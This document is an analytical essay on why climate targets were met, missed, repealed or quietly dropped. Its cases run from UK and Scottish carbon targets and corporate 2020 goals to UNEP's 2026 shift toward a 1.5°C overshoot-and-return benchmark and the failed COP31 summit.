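Britain beat its first three carbon budgets by 36 million, 384 million and 391 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Final Statement for the Third Carbon Budget* (2024). In the foreword, Claire Coutinho, then energy secretary, presented this as proof of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its targets. The Climate Change Committee gave most of the credit to outside events. *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reports that the committee attributed about half of the 391 million tonnes to an unexpectedly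 tight EU cap on emissions from power stations and factories, and most of the rest to weak economic growth and the fall in travel during the pandemic.

Until 2020, Britain's carbon accounts for sites under the EU cap used the country's share of the cap instead of actual emissions. When that share turned out smaller than officials had assumed in 2009, the national total fell, even if emissions from homes and roads had not changed.

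In 2019 ministers had to decide what to do with the 384 million tonnes left over from the second budget. The Committee's chairman, Deben, advised them not to carry any of it forward (*Carry-forward of surplus emissions*). According to Utility Week, ministers kept 88 million tonnes anyway, in case a revision of the baseline made later budgets harder to meet. Gabbatiss describes this as the first time a government had ignored the Committee's advice. Ministers later told the Committee that they would not use the 88 million tonnes (Climate Change Committee, *Future emissions targets must not be loosened*, 2024).

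Adding the whole surplus from the third budget to the budget for 2023–2027 would have let emissions rise by as much as 15% from their 2022 level. The Committee estimated that getting back on course for the next budget would then have required cutting emissions twice as fast as the government planned. Coutinho announced in May 2024 that she would not carry the surplus forward. The targets held, but in both cases they depended on a minister choosing not to use a legal power.

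### Scotland's 2030 target

In 2019, while the Scottish Parliament was debating a new climate law, the Committee, which also advises Scotland, recommended cutting emissions 70% from 1990 levels by 2030. The government adopted that figure. At the final vote, Labour and the Liberal Democrats proposed 75% and the Greens 80%, and during the debate the government accepted 75%, which no adviser had recommended. The law also required a 56% cut by 2020 and net zero by 2045, and it set targets for the years in between by drawing a straight line from each milestone to the next.

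Scotland met its 2020 target with a cut of 58.7%. Kerr attributes this largely to the pandemic, since emissions had fallen by 12% in a single year. Emissions rose by 2.4% in 2021. In 2022 they were 50% below 1990 levels, short of the 53.8% target, and Scotland had missed nine annual targets in 13 years.

In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee judged that Scotland's 2030 target was no longer credible. Meeting it would have required emissions outside electricity, aviation and shipping to fall nine times as fast as they had over the previous nine years. The Scottish Government accepted this in April. Parliament passed a repeal on 5 November, and it became law on 22 November, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Act 2024* (2024). The Act replaced the annual and interim targets with carbon budgets, usually covering five years each,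 and kept the target of net zero by 2045.

Scotland would probably have missed its 2030 target even if the target had been its advisers' 70% rather than 75%, though by less. From 1990 to 2022 it cut its emissions by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year. After that, it needed to cut 3.1 points a year to reach 75%, and would have needed 2.5 to reach 70%.

The Committee also told members of the Scottish Parliament that the target had delayed real action. Ministers had a legal duty to publish a climate plan that met the targets. No credible plan could reach 75%, and the Committee understood that the Lord Advocate, the Scottish government's chief legal adviser, would not let ministers publish an unlawful one. Ministers had already postponed the draft due in November 2023, blaming the UK government's retreat on climate policy, so Scotland went without an up-to-date plan for any target. If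 the Committee is right, a legal duty that would normally force a government to act instead delayed action once the target was out of reach. The Committee was inferring the government's reasons from outside, though its chief executive had doubted the official explanation from the start.

The Committee credited ministers with admitting the problem, but feared that Scotland would end up with "empty-vessel legislation". Later events partly support that fear. *Watchdog urges Scotland to take action after repeatedly missing climate targets*, a press article reposted on e-mc2.gr, reports that the 75% cut may now come up to six years late and that ministers have since abandoned a target to reduce car travel by 20% by 2030.

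### Late money and a Canadian milestone

In 2009 rich countries promised that by 2020 they would provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year for dealing with climate change. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count, put the 2020 total at $83.3 billion. The donors kept the goal, and in October 2021 they published a plan in which they expected to reach it in 2023. According to the OECD, they passed it in 2022, with $115.9 billion.

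The donors were two years late, or much later by a stricter count. The official total counts loans at face value, although borrowers must repay them. Oxfam, the development charity, estimated the real value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion. The promise never specified how to count loans, so both figures are consistent with it.

Canada has yet to achieve any of its emissions goals, according to the Canadian Climate Institute (2026), a research organisation. A 2021 law was supposed to change this by requiring the government to set targets, publish plans and report on progress. The government added an interim objective of cutting emissions to 20% below 2005 levels by 2026, on the way to a cut of 40–45% by 2030. Canada's environment commissioner, who audits climate policy for parliament, told a committee that one hope behind the earlier date was that "deadlines drive action" (openparliament.ca).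 The commissioner said the past 30 years had proved that merely hoping to meet the 2030 target was not enough.

Canada will almost certainly miss its 2026 objective, although the figures for that year will not come out until 2028. The government projects emissions cuts of 21% by 2030 with existing policies and 28% with additional ones, according to the IEA's *2025 Progress Report on the 2030 Emissions Reduction Plan*. With existing policies, Canada would reach its 2026 target level about four years late. Prime Minister Mark Carney has already said that the country will miss its 2030 and 2035 targets under the current plan, according to Climate Scorecard's *Canada*.

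The early milestone and the reporting duty exposed the failure well before 2030, but they haven't yet produced a remedy. Climate Policy Radar's *2025 Progress Report on Canada's 2030 Emissions Reduction Plan* (2026) summarises the institute's view that the government's latest report gives a credible account of where the country stands but no adequate response to the growing gap.

### The banks that left before the date

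The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. Its members promised to bring the emissions behind their loans and investments to net zero by 2050, with interim targets for 2030. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Large banks began leaving the alliance in late 2024. Donald Trump had just won the American election, and some members of Congress alleged that belonging to the alliance broke competition law. In April 2025 the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). In August it suspended its work and asked members to vote on whether it should end membership and become a source of guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

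A parallel group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). That October, the group stopped requiring members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

The banks left their climate alliance when membership became politically and legally risky, not because a target had come due. Their 2030 targets were still five years away. Some kept their targets after leaving. Wells Fargo dropped its goals for both 2030 and 2050, but in early 2025 the other five major American banks still had theirs, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reports that Singapore's banks also kept their plans. But a bank that now abandons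 its target no longer has an alliance to answer to.

### A thousand corporate targets for 2020

The alliance closed publicly, but a company can drop its own target by no longer mentioning it. In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut its emissions intensity, meaning emissions relative to the amount of flying, by about 17% from 2013. In 2020 its financial statements omitted that target and included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Half-empty planes may have worsened its emissions intensity in 2020, but the statements did not explain the omission.

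Accounting researchers Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had reported an emissions target for 2020 to CDP, a non-profit platform for environmental disclosure. Of these, 633 (61%) reported meeting their target and 88 (8%) reported missing it. The other 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on the target or had moved it into the future. *Nature Climate Change* published the study in 2025, and *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* describes an early version of it.

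Among the companies that reported a result, 88% had succeeded. That figure overstates the success rate, because a company that expects to fail has a reason not to report. Lu and colleagues could check 117 of the 320 companies that reported nothing, those with a target for total emissions, and 63% of the 117 were on course to miss it. If the same share applies to all 320, about 200 of them failed, and the failure rate across the whole sample was around 28%. It could be anywhere from 16% to 35%, depending on how the unchecked companies did. These results came in a year when the pandemic should have made emissions targets easier to meet.

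The 88 companies that admitted to CDP that they had failed to meet their targets rarely said so elsewhere. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged that the company had not fully reached its target, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about the failure. Searches of two news databases found coverage of three of the failures, all at companies that had already acknowledged them in their own reports, and no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

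Lu and colleagues found no significant reaction to the failures in share prices or trading volumes, and no significant harm to the companies in shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. Investors also can't react to failures that nobody reports, so the result does not prove that they would ignore a well-publicised one.

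Companies benefit from announcing new targets, which the media cover widely and rating agencies treat as good news. A company can therefore let a target lapse without comment and benefit again from announcing the next one. Finnair's sequence of targets fits this pattern, whatever the airline's motives. Distant dates make this easier because, as Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) point out in a paper on long-term net-zero targets, such promises are highly visible but hard to verify in the near term. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce in advance when they will report their results, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

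### Why some targets held

Four features might explain why the outcomes differed: a near-term interim step, an independent body that reports every year, a legal duty to meet the target, and a penalty for missing it. The table compares the cases.

| Target | Interim steps | Independent yearly check | Legal duty | Cost of missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines for firms | Met |
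| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | Weak | Yes | Yes | Tighter limit in the next period | Met with help, after two countries stayed out or left |
| UK, 2018–2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Court challenges | Met with help |
| Scotland, 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Court challenges | Repealed |
| Climate finance, 2020 | No | Partly | No | None | Two years late |
| Canada, 2026 | Itself a step towards 2030 | Partly | To plan and report | None | Almost certain to miss |
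| Banking alliance, 2050 | Yes, 2030 | No | No | None | Alliance closed |
| Companies, 2020 | Varied | No | Rarely | None detected | 31% vanished |

Governments met three of the four targets that carried a legal duty and none of the others, but a legal duty was not enough in Scotland. Scotland had annual targets, the same advisers as the UK government and a duty on ministers to meet the targets, yet it still abandoned its target. The clearest difference from the UK is how much the target demanded. Officials set the UK budget for 2018–2022 when the goal for 2050 was an 80% cut, and the country beat it by 15%. Scotland's politicians chose a higher target than their advisers had recommended.

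Governments may also be more willing to make a target legally binding when they expect to meet it. If so, binding targets may be met because they are easy, and making a hard target binding might achieve little. Kyoto is consistent with this. A country that missed its limit had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but Canada avoided the penalty by withdrawing. The perfect compliance rate covers only the countries that stayed, much as the 88% success rate covers only the companies that reported.

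Eight cases can't settle the matter. Four features that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and several of the cases share the same combination. There is no control group of similar governments without the features. Choosing well-documented cases also favours targets that someone was monitoring. The financial crisis and the pandemic helped several governments at once, so the cases aren't fully independent. The corporate study is far larger, but nearly all its targets were voluntary, so it can't show how the same companies would have behaved under a legal duty.

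The evidence is better on whether anyone notices a failure. When Scotland fell behind, its advisers said so every year, and ministers eventually had to ask parliament to change the law. Hundreds of companies that fell behind stopped reporting, and no newspaper in the databases covered it. In each case the mechanism can be observed directly rather than inferred from the outcomes. But Canada shows that a government can report a failure accurately and still not correct it.

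The length of time an interim target covers may matter as much as having one. The Committee advised Scotland to replace annual targets with five-year budgets because a mild winter can decide whether a country meets a target for a single year. A five-year total evens out the weather, but a pandemic or a long slump can still distort it, as Britain's surpluses show.

Of these features, a cost for missing the target has the least evidence behind it. Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting professor at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that corporate targets become much more credible where companies pay a substantial price for carbon, because they then pay for every tonne they fail to cut. The EU's result is consistent with that, but it is only one case, and companies paid the carbon price whether or not the EU as a whole was on course for its target.

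## What happened to the 1.5°C limit as its budget ran out

No single government could meet the 1.5°C limit, or repeal it the way Scotland repealed its 2030 target. The limit stayed in the Paris Agreement as its carbon budget shrank, but scientists and UN officials changed what they meant by keeping to it. At first they meant staying below 1.5°C, then exceeding it by less than 0.1°C, and by the autumn of 2026 exceeding it by 0.2°C or 0.3°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

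### From staying below to coming back

The Paris Agreement does not mention overshoot, and the plain reading of its text is that warming should stay below 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2018 report loosened that standard slightly by also accepting pathways that exceed the limit by less than 0.1°C. "No or limited overshoot" then became the usual test of whether a plan was compatible with 1.5°C.

By late 2025 it was unclear whether the UN thought warming could still stay below 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' promises with what the temperature limits require. In an explainer on the 2025 edition, UNEP said staying below 1.5°C was still possible ("Technically, yes") but called the odds slim. Secretary-General António Guterres, however, said in his message for the report's launch that scientists now considered a temporary overshoot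 inevitable (*With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*, United Nations, 2025). Staying below the limit would have required cutting emissions 55% from 2019 levels by 2035, according to Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*. In April 2026, Germanwatch's *What does exceeding the 1.5°C limit mean* still described limited overshoot as theoretically possible if the world more than halved its emissions by 2030.

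UNEP abandoned that position in its September 2026 report, *Limiting Overshoot*. Its executive director, Inger Andersen, wrote in the foreword that the goal "must now be approached from above". Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that this was the first time UNEP had called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely. *Limiting Overshoot* describes exceeding the limit and returning as the "best remaining option", not an acceptable one. Borenstein, in *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, called it a "strategic retreat".

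### UNEP's new benchmark

The Emissions Gap Report followed on 21 October. Its executive summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair (2026) reposted, states that the opportunity to close the gap with no or limited overshoot "has been lost". UNEP based this on new scenarios that will also inform the next IPCC assessment. The scenarios start from actual emissions up to 2025 and limit how quickly the modelled world can change, so that the pathways stay feasible and sustainable. None keeps the overshoot below 0.1°C.

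UNEP therefore chose a new benchmark, the scenario with the lowest overshoot still available. Even if every country did its part, this scenario would have a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, around the middle of the century, and only about a 50% chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C or below by 2100. It can sound safer than it is if readers apply the 66% to both outcomes.

The table compares the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that this scenario requires with those that countries have promised, all relative to 2025.

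| Year | Cut required | Range across pathways | Cut if countries fully meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 15–36% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 30–60% | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% | 60–76% | – |

The old benchmark, a 43% cut between 2019 and 2030, required emissions to fall by an average of 5.0% a year. The new one requires them to fall by 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, even though it leads to a higher peak temperature.

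The warming expected if countries meet their pledges has also risen. In 2025 UNEP estimated that fully implementing the pledges would limit warming this century to 2.3–2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). In 2026 it estimated 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author, attributes the change to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*. Almost all of the G20 major economies have now submitted plans for 2035, but Mail & Guardian reports that only Mexico used its latest plan to strengthen its 2030 target.

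### How carbon removal extends the date

In UNEP's new scenario, CO2 emissions reach net zero in about 2050 (range 2046 to 2058), almost the same date as in the IPCC's 2018 pathways. The budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C has since fallen from 580 billion tonnes to 130 billion, but carbon dioxide removal makes up the difference in the new scenario.

On a rough calculation, if emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year at the start of 2026 to zero at the start of 2050, the world would emit about another 500 billion tonnes, which is about 370 billion more than the budget. At the IPCC's best estimate of the TCRE, the excess would add about 0.17°C, so warming would peak at nearly 1.7°C. Returning to 1.5°C would mean removing roughly as much CO2 as the excess. UNEP's figure for removal over the century is about 320 billion tonnes, or eight years of global emissions.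 It is probably lower because emissions in UNEP's scenario fall faster at first. Without any removal, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero in early 2032 to stay within the budget. Assuming that someone will remove the excess later therefore delays the net-zero date by about 18 years.

This kind of extension is possible because removing CO2 lowers the temperature by roughly as much as emitting the same amount raised it. As CO2 is removed, oceans and forests release some of the carbon they had absorbed, so the amount in the air falls by less than the amount removed, just as it rose by less than the amount emitted.

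But it is doubtful that CO2 removal can reach the scale UNEP assumes. Projects that capture CO2 from the air and bury it are still small, and Eos counts just 12 successful ones. They would have to spread faster than solar power did. Storage space may also run short. UNEP warns that just staying at net zero could fill the estimated capacity of the world's sedimentary basins by 2200. Planting forests is cheaper, but it competes with farming for land, and wildfires can release the carbon again. Removing 320 billion tonnes would cost £64 trillion at £200 a tonne, the price Allen used in 2019 to illustrate the cost of delay.

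According to Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut*, UNEP concludes that even an optimistic expansion of carbon removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. The peak temperature therefore matters a great deal. UNEP expects a return to 1.5°C by 2100 to become increasingly difficult once warming passes 1.8°C.

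Even a successful return to 1.5°C would not undo all the damage. Melted ice sheets would take far longer than a century to grow back, so the sea would stay higher, and extinct species would not return. Debra Roberts of the University of KwaZulu-Natal, who co-wrote *Limiting Overshoot*, said that going back to 1.5°C "doesn't mean we return to the same world we left", according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5°C warming target, UN declares*. The report projects that a sea-level rise of only 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Roberts also said that losing plants and animals weakens nature's ability to take up carbon. That loss can make it harder to return to 1.5°C.

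### The Climate Action Tracker and the Antalya summit

The Climate Action Tracker, an independent project run by research groups including Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, published its own update on 12 November. The table compares UNEP's projections for this century with the tracker's projections for 2100, as reported in LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* and Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026).

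| If governments ... | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| keep their current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| also meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |
| meet every target they have announced (most optimistic case) | – | 1.9°C |

The Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024 and 2.6°C in 2025, so it has barely changed in five years. The Tracker says climate action stalled throughout that period and warns of an "irrecoverable overshoot". Strictly, that phrase is a contradiction, because an overshoot implies that the temperature later comes back down to the limit.

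Keeping the overshoot as small as possible would require emissions to fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050, according to Europa Press' *Las políticas actuales encaminan al mundo a un calentamiento de 2,7 °C*. Compounded from 2025, these rates would cut emissions by about 18% by 2030 and 43% by 2035, very close to UNEP's benchmark. The Tracker calls for a more ambitious end point, with warming below 1.5°C by 2100 and, if possible, down to 1.2–1.3°C, according to Segye Ilbo's *1.5도 지킬 창 닫혔다”… 남은 건 '되돌리기' 싸움*.

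Governments were by then meeting in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, where the Turkish and Australian hosts proposed a joint political statement, the Antalya Pact. Its final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, and warned that the carbon budget was shrinking rapidly. It also acknowledged that temperatures were projected to overshoot 1.5°C and that countries needed to limit the size and duration of the overshoot, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

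The draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed at the 2023 COP in Dubai to move away from them. It did call for expanding carbon capture to billions of tonnes by 2035. Carbon capture usually means catching CO2 at a power station or factory before it reaches the air. This prevents new emissions but does not remove CO2 already in the air, so it cannot by itself bring the temperature back down.

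allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected the draft text. The EU objected that it overemphasised carbon capture and could suggest that the technology was a substitute for cutting emissions. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit reference to phasing out fossil fuels, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The summit ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overarching agreement. A separate negotiating track on cutting emissions also ended without a decision, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

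### Whether anyone admitted failure

Asayama and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that politicians would extend the climate deadline by counting a later return to the limit as success. Oliver Geden, a political scientist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, had made a sharper argument in his 2015 *Nature* article *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*. He pointed out that advisers had for years told governments that time was running out for the 2°C limit but that they could still meet it if they acted now. Emissions kept rising, but the message stayed the same because modellers kept the limit within reach by assuming large amounts of future carbon removal. Geden thought advisers were under pressure to fit their findings to what politicians wanted to hear. He later extended the criticism to carbon budgets, arguing that nobody has to declare the target missed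 if governments can overdraw a budget and repay it decades later.

UNEP's change of benchmark supports much of this. When UNEP answered "Technically, yes" in November 2025, it was relying on the 1.5°C scenario in its 2025 report, which wrongly assumed that emissions had begun to fall in 2020. The new benchmark also makes the shortfall look more than a third smaller, though UNEP published both figures. Countries' pledges (including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid) would leave 2035 emissions 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent above the new scenario, compared with 25 billion above the old one.

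But the strong form of Geden's claim, that nobody ever declares failure, no longer holds. Andersen told *The Guardian* that UNEP used to describe 1.5°C as achievable with a herculean effort, and that the effort "was not made". *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026) quotes her as saying, "We procrastinated and now we are saying this window has closed". The Climate Action Tracker also declared the window closed. Geden's critics could fairly cite both as examples of advisers giving politicians bad news.

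A weaker version of his argument still holds, because UNEP declared one pathway lost and, in the same report, offered another that it describes as still aligned with the Paris Agreement. The world had already begun to fall behind the new scenario when UNEP published it. The scenario assumes stringent cuts from 2025, but emissions that year were about the same as in 2024, and the Global Carbon Budget team expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by only 0.4% in 2026, according to LBC.

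UNEP can't repeat this kind of extension for long. Five more years of emissions at today's level would add about 0.1°C to the peak, so the best available 1.5°C scenario starting in 2030 would peak at about 1.8–1.9°C. That is at or above the level where UNEP expects a return to 1.5°C this century to become increasingly difficult. The scenario would also look much like UNEP's present one for staying below 2°C, which peaks at 1.9°C.

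Whether politicians avoided admitting failure is less clear. The Antalya draft acknowledged the overshoot, and the reported objections were about fossil fuels, carbon capture and money, not that acknowledgement. The collapse of the talks is therefore weak evidence that governments were avoiding the admission.

The late admission may have delayed preparations for higher warming. In Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate reality 1.5C overshoot* (2026), Roberts said that governments now have to reorganise climate policy around an overshoot and that "none of our plans are prepared for that". A coastal city that planned its flood defences assuming warming would stop at 1.5°C has lost years in which it could have planned for 1.8°C.

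### Whether a return path keeps up the pressure

Defenders of the new approach answer that passing 1.5°C is no reason to stop trying. National Herald's *World has lost opportunity to stay below 1.5°C* describes the limit as a politically agreed threshold, not a point at which the effects of climate change suddenly jump. On this view, a target that people try to return to is better than one they abandon at 1.51°C. Guterres said "Overshoot is not surrender", according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). UNEP still calls 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition", according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026).

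The physical part of this argument is sound but incomplete. Each tenth of a degree adds to the harm, whichever side of 1.5°C it falls on. But UNEP warns that a higher or longer overshoot raises the risk of irreversible changes, so time spent above the limit adds to that risk even if the temperature later comes back down.

The political part depends on how strict the new target is. Unlike the "1.5°C by 2100" of the Glasgow draft, UNEP's benchmark includes cuts for 2030, 2035 and 2040, which anyone can compare with actual emissions within a few years of each date. Its annual cuts are also steeper than the old ones. This makes it a much firmer target, although the return to 1.5°C is still due long after the governments that promise it have left office.

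Some people who want to preserve the limit disliked how UNEP handled the change. Climate Analytics, a research group, complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that *Limiting Overshoot* barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. The group's chief executive, Bill Hare, did not dispute that the world would exceed 1.5°C, but warned in November against using that as an excuse for defeatism. Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist who was not involved in the report, told Borenstein that the return path was absolutely the best hope but absolutely not likely.

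So far there is no sign that the new benchmark has made governments do more. Segye Ilbo reported that 158 countries had submitted targets for 2035 by 6 November, covering about 90% of global emissions, but the Tracker's projection of warming under countries' pledges stayed at 2.6°C. Many of those countries wrote their targets before UNEP changed its benchmark, however, and a summit held one month after the change is a poor test of its influence. The Antalya talks also took place without the United States and in what Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, called the most fraught geopolitical environment in living memory.

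Ajay Mathur, a former Indian climate negotiator, credits the Paris Agreement with helping to lower projected warming from nearly 4°C to around 2.8°C. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios anticipated. The 1.5°C limit may have contributed to both changes even though the world is going to exceed it, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without it.

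A better test will come in 2028, when governments next review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. The next IPCC reports still have no agreed date. If they come too late for that review, governments may have to judge their progress against the previous assessment, whose scenarios UNEP now considers outdated.

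## How the public responded to climate deadlines

Most of the public knew the 1.5°C limit as a countdown, and few people read the scenarios and draft treaty texts in which its meaning changed. Campaigners expected the countdown to prompt people to act. Asayama and colleagues expected it to alarm people who were already worried, put off everyone else and, once a date had passed uneventfully, damage trust in climate science.

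### The protests of 2018 and 2019

Climate protests grew quickly after the IPCC's report of October 2018. In March 2019 pupils in more than a hundred countries went on strike. In April Extinction Rebellion, a British civil disobedience group, blocked roads and bridges in London for more than a week. On 1 May the House of Commons became the first national parliament to declare a climate emergency.

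Asayama and colleagues wrote that the "12 years" headlines "sparked" all of this and the American proposal for a Green New Deal. They based this on the order of events, without data, but some of the activity began before the headlines. Greta Thunberg began her strike outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018, seven weeks before the report came out. Sweden had just had a summer of record heat and forest fires, and a general election was three weeks away. Extinction Rebellion's founders set up the group that spring and launched it publicly at the end of October. Darebin, a council in the suburbs of Melbourne, had declared a climate emergency in December 2016.

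The slogan may have helped the strikes, the group and the declarations grow, but it did not start them. Thunberg used it in January 2019, when she told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world was less than 12 years away from being unable to undo its mistakes. Wagner and Samaras described a growing number of people, most of them young, repeating the figure.

Roz Pidcock, who used to run communications for the IPCC's working group on physical science, thought it hard to argue that the 2030 slogan had not worked, because it featured so heavily in the surge of public attention. Her judgement deserves some weight because she had no reason to favour the slogan. Herr's *Stop the Clock* reports that the 2030 figure was never part of the group's planned messaging and came as a surprise to her. But the slogan's appearance on thousands of placards shows that protesters liked it, which doesn't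 establish that it led them to protest.

To isolate the slogan's effect, a researcher would need places where people heard about the report without the slogan, but newspapers in many countries printed both on the same day. Even then, the effects of the report and the slogan would be hard to separate from those of the hot summer and Thunberg's own appeal.

Extinction Rebellion's main demand, that Britain reach net zero by 2025, is another reason not to give the slogan too much credit. The slogan pointed to 2030, and the pathways in the report reached net zero CO2 around 2050, so the activists must have chosen 2025 on other grounds. A campaigner can defend such a date as an opening bid or by arguing that rich countries should go first. Ministers did tighten the 2050 target eight weeks after the Commons declared an emergency, but they had asked for the review behind that change before Extinction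 Rebellion's launch. The protests therefore can't have started the change, though they may have made it easier. In 2025, the legal limit on British emissions was still about 390 million tonnes a year.

### What people remembered

People can respond to a deadline without remembering it correctly. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) tested whether politicians and voters knew about the IPCC's 2022 statement on emissions peaking before 2025. In autumn 2023, polling companies put the same question to 100 British MPs and to members of the public in four countries. They told respondents that an IPCC report had given a time by which global emissions must peak to limit warming to 1.5°C, and asked them to choose the year, guessing if necessary, from options at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050.

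| Group | Sample | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs | 100 | 14.9% | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| Public, Britain | 2,002 | 14.2% | 31.8% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
| Public, Canada | 1,542 | 11.3% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 35.5% |
| Public, Chile | 1,514 | 13.9% | 37.3% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| Public, Germany | 2,177 | 9.9% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 37.6% |

Kenny and Geese count 2025 as the right answer, so at least 85% of every group got it wrong. All the wrong answers overstated how long the world had, because the list offered no year before 2025. Someone who wrongly believed that the IPCC had said 2015 could not have chosen that year.

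The low scores are close to what guessing would produce. With six options, people choosing at random would have picked 2025 about 17% of the time. The MPs' 15% is compatible with guessing, since the margin of error for 100 people is around seven points. All four publics did slightly worse than chance, which suggests that some people had a reason to choose other years. About a fifth of people in Britain and Canada chose 2050, and Kenny and Geese suspect that they were thinking of the net-zero target. The year 2030 may have been popular because people remembered "twelve years", or just because it was the nearest year that seemed realistic.

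The "right" answer is doubtful, since several of the scientists involved had meant that emissions should already be falling. Respondents who understood this had to choose 2025, the same answer as those who thought emissions could safely rise for two more years. Kenny and Geese cite a BBC headline that called the finding "key" as evidence of its prominence, but the full headline also said that people had widely misinterpreted it.

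Among MPs, 27% of Labour members (about eight people) chose 2025, compared with 9% of Conservatives (about four). A much larger sample of the parties' voters showed the same gap, so it is probably real. Younger people gave answers closer to 2025 in all four countries. So did people who worried more about climate change and people less inclined to believe in conspiracies, except in Chile. Asayama and colleagues expected roughly this pattern, but worried people may simply read more climate news, whether or not it contains a deadline.

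Kenny and Geese think MPs' lack of knowledge may be one reason why Britain is off course for its 2030 target. The MPs they surveyed would hold office until 2024, for nearly all the time left before the supposed peak. They acknowledge that an MP who knows the year can ignore it, and that one who gets it wrong can still vote for strict policies for other reasons. Their survey does show that most legislators can fail to pick a date out of a list of six even when it has appeared in headlines from the *Daily Mail* to *The Economist*.

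### Experiments on deadlines

Patrice Kohl of the University of Central Florida and Neil Stenhouse of the Organizing Empowerment Project tested how people respond to a climate deadline. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to three groups, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful climate action, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the control group read nothing.

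People who read the deadline article considered climate change more severe than the control group did and were more supportive of political action. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and collectively. Kohl found no sign that the deadline made people feel helpless, as critics had feared. The article refuting the deadline also made people feel more capable, perhaps because they read that action helps at any time, but it did not significantly raise support for political action.

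The experiment gives only weak evidence that the deadline persuades people better than the more accurate message, because the key comparisons are with people who read nothing. Any vivid article on climate change might have raised concern. One article's effect can also be statistically significant while the other's narrowly misses, even if the two effects are almost the same. The university's account gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it is unclear how much support a deadline adds.

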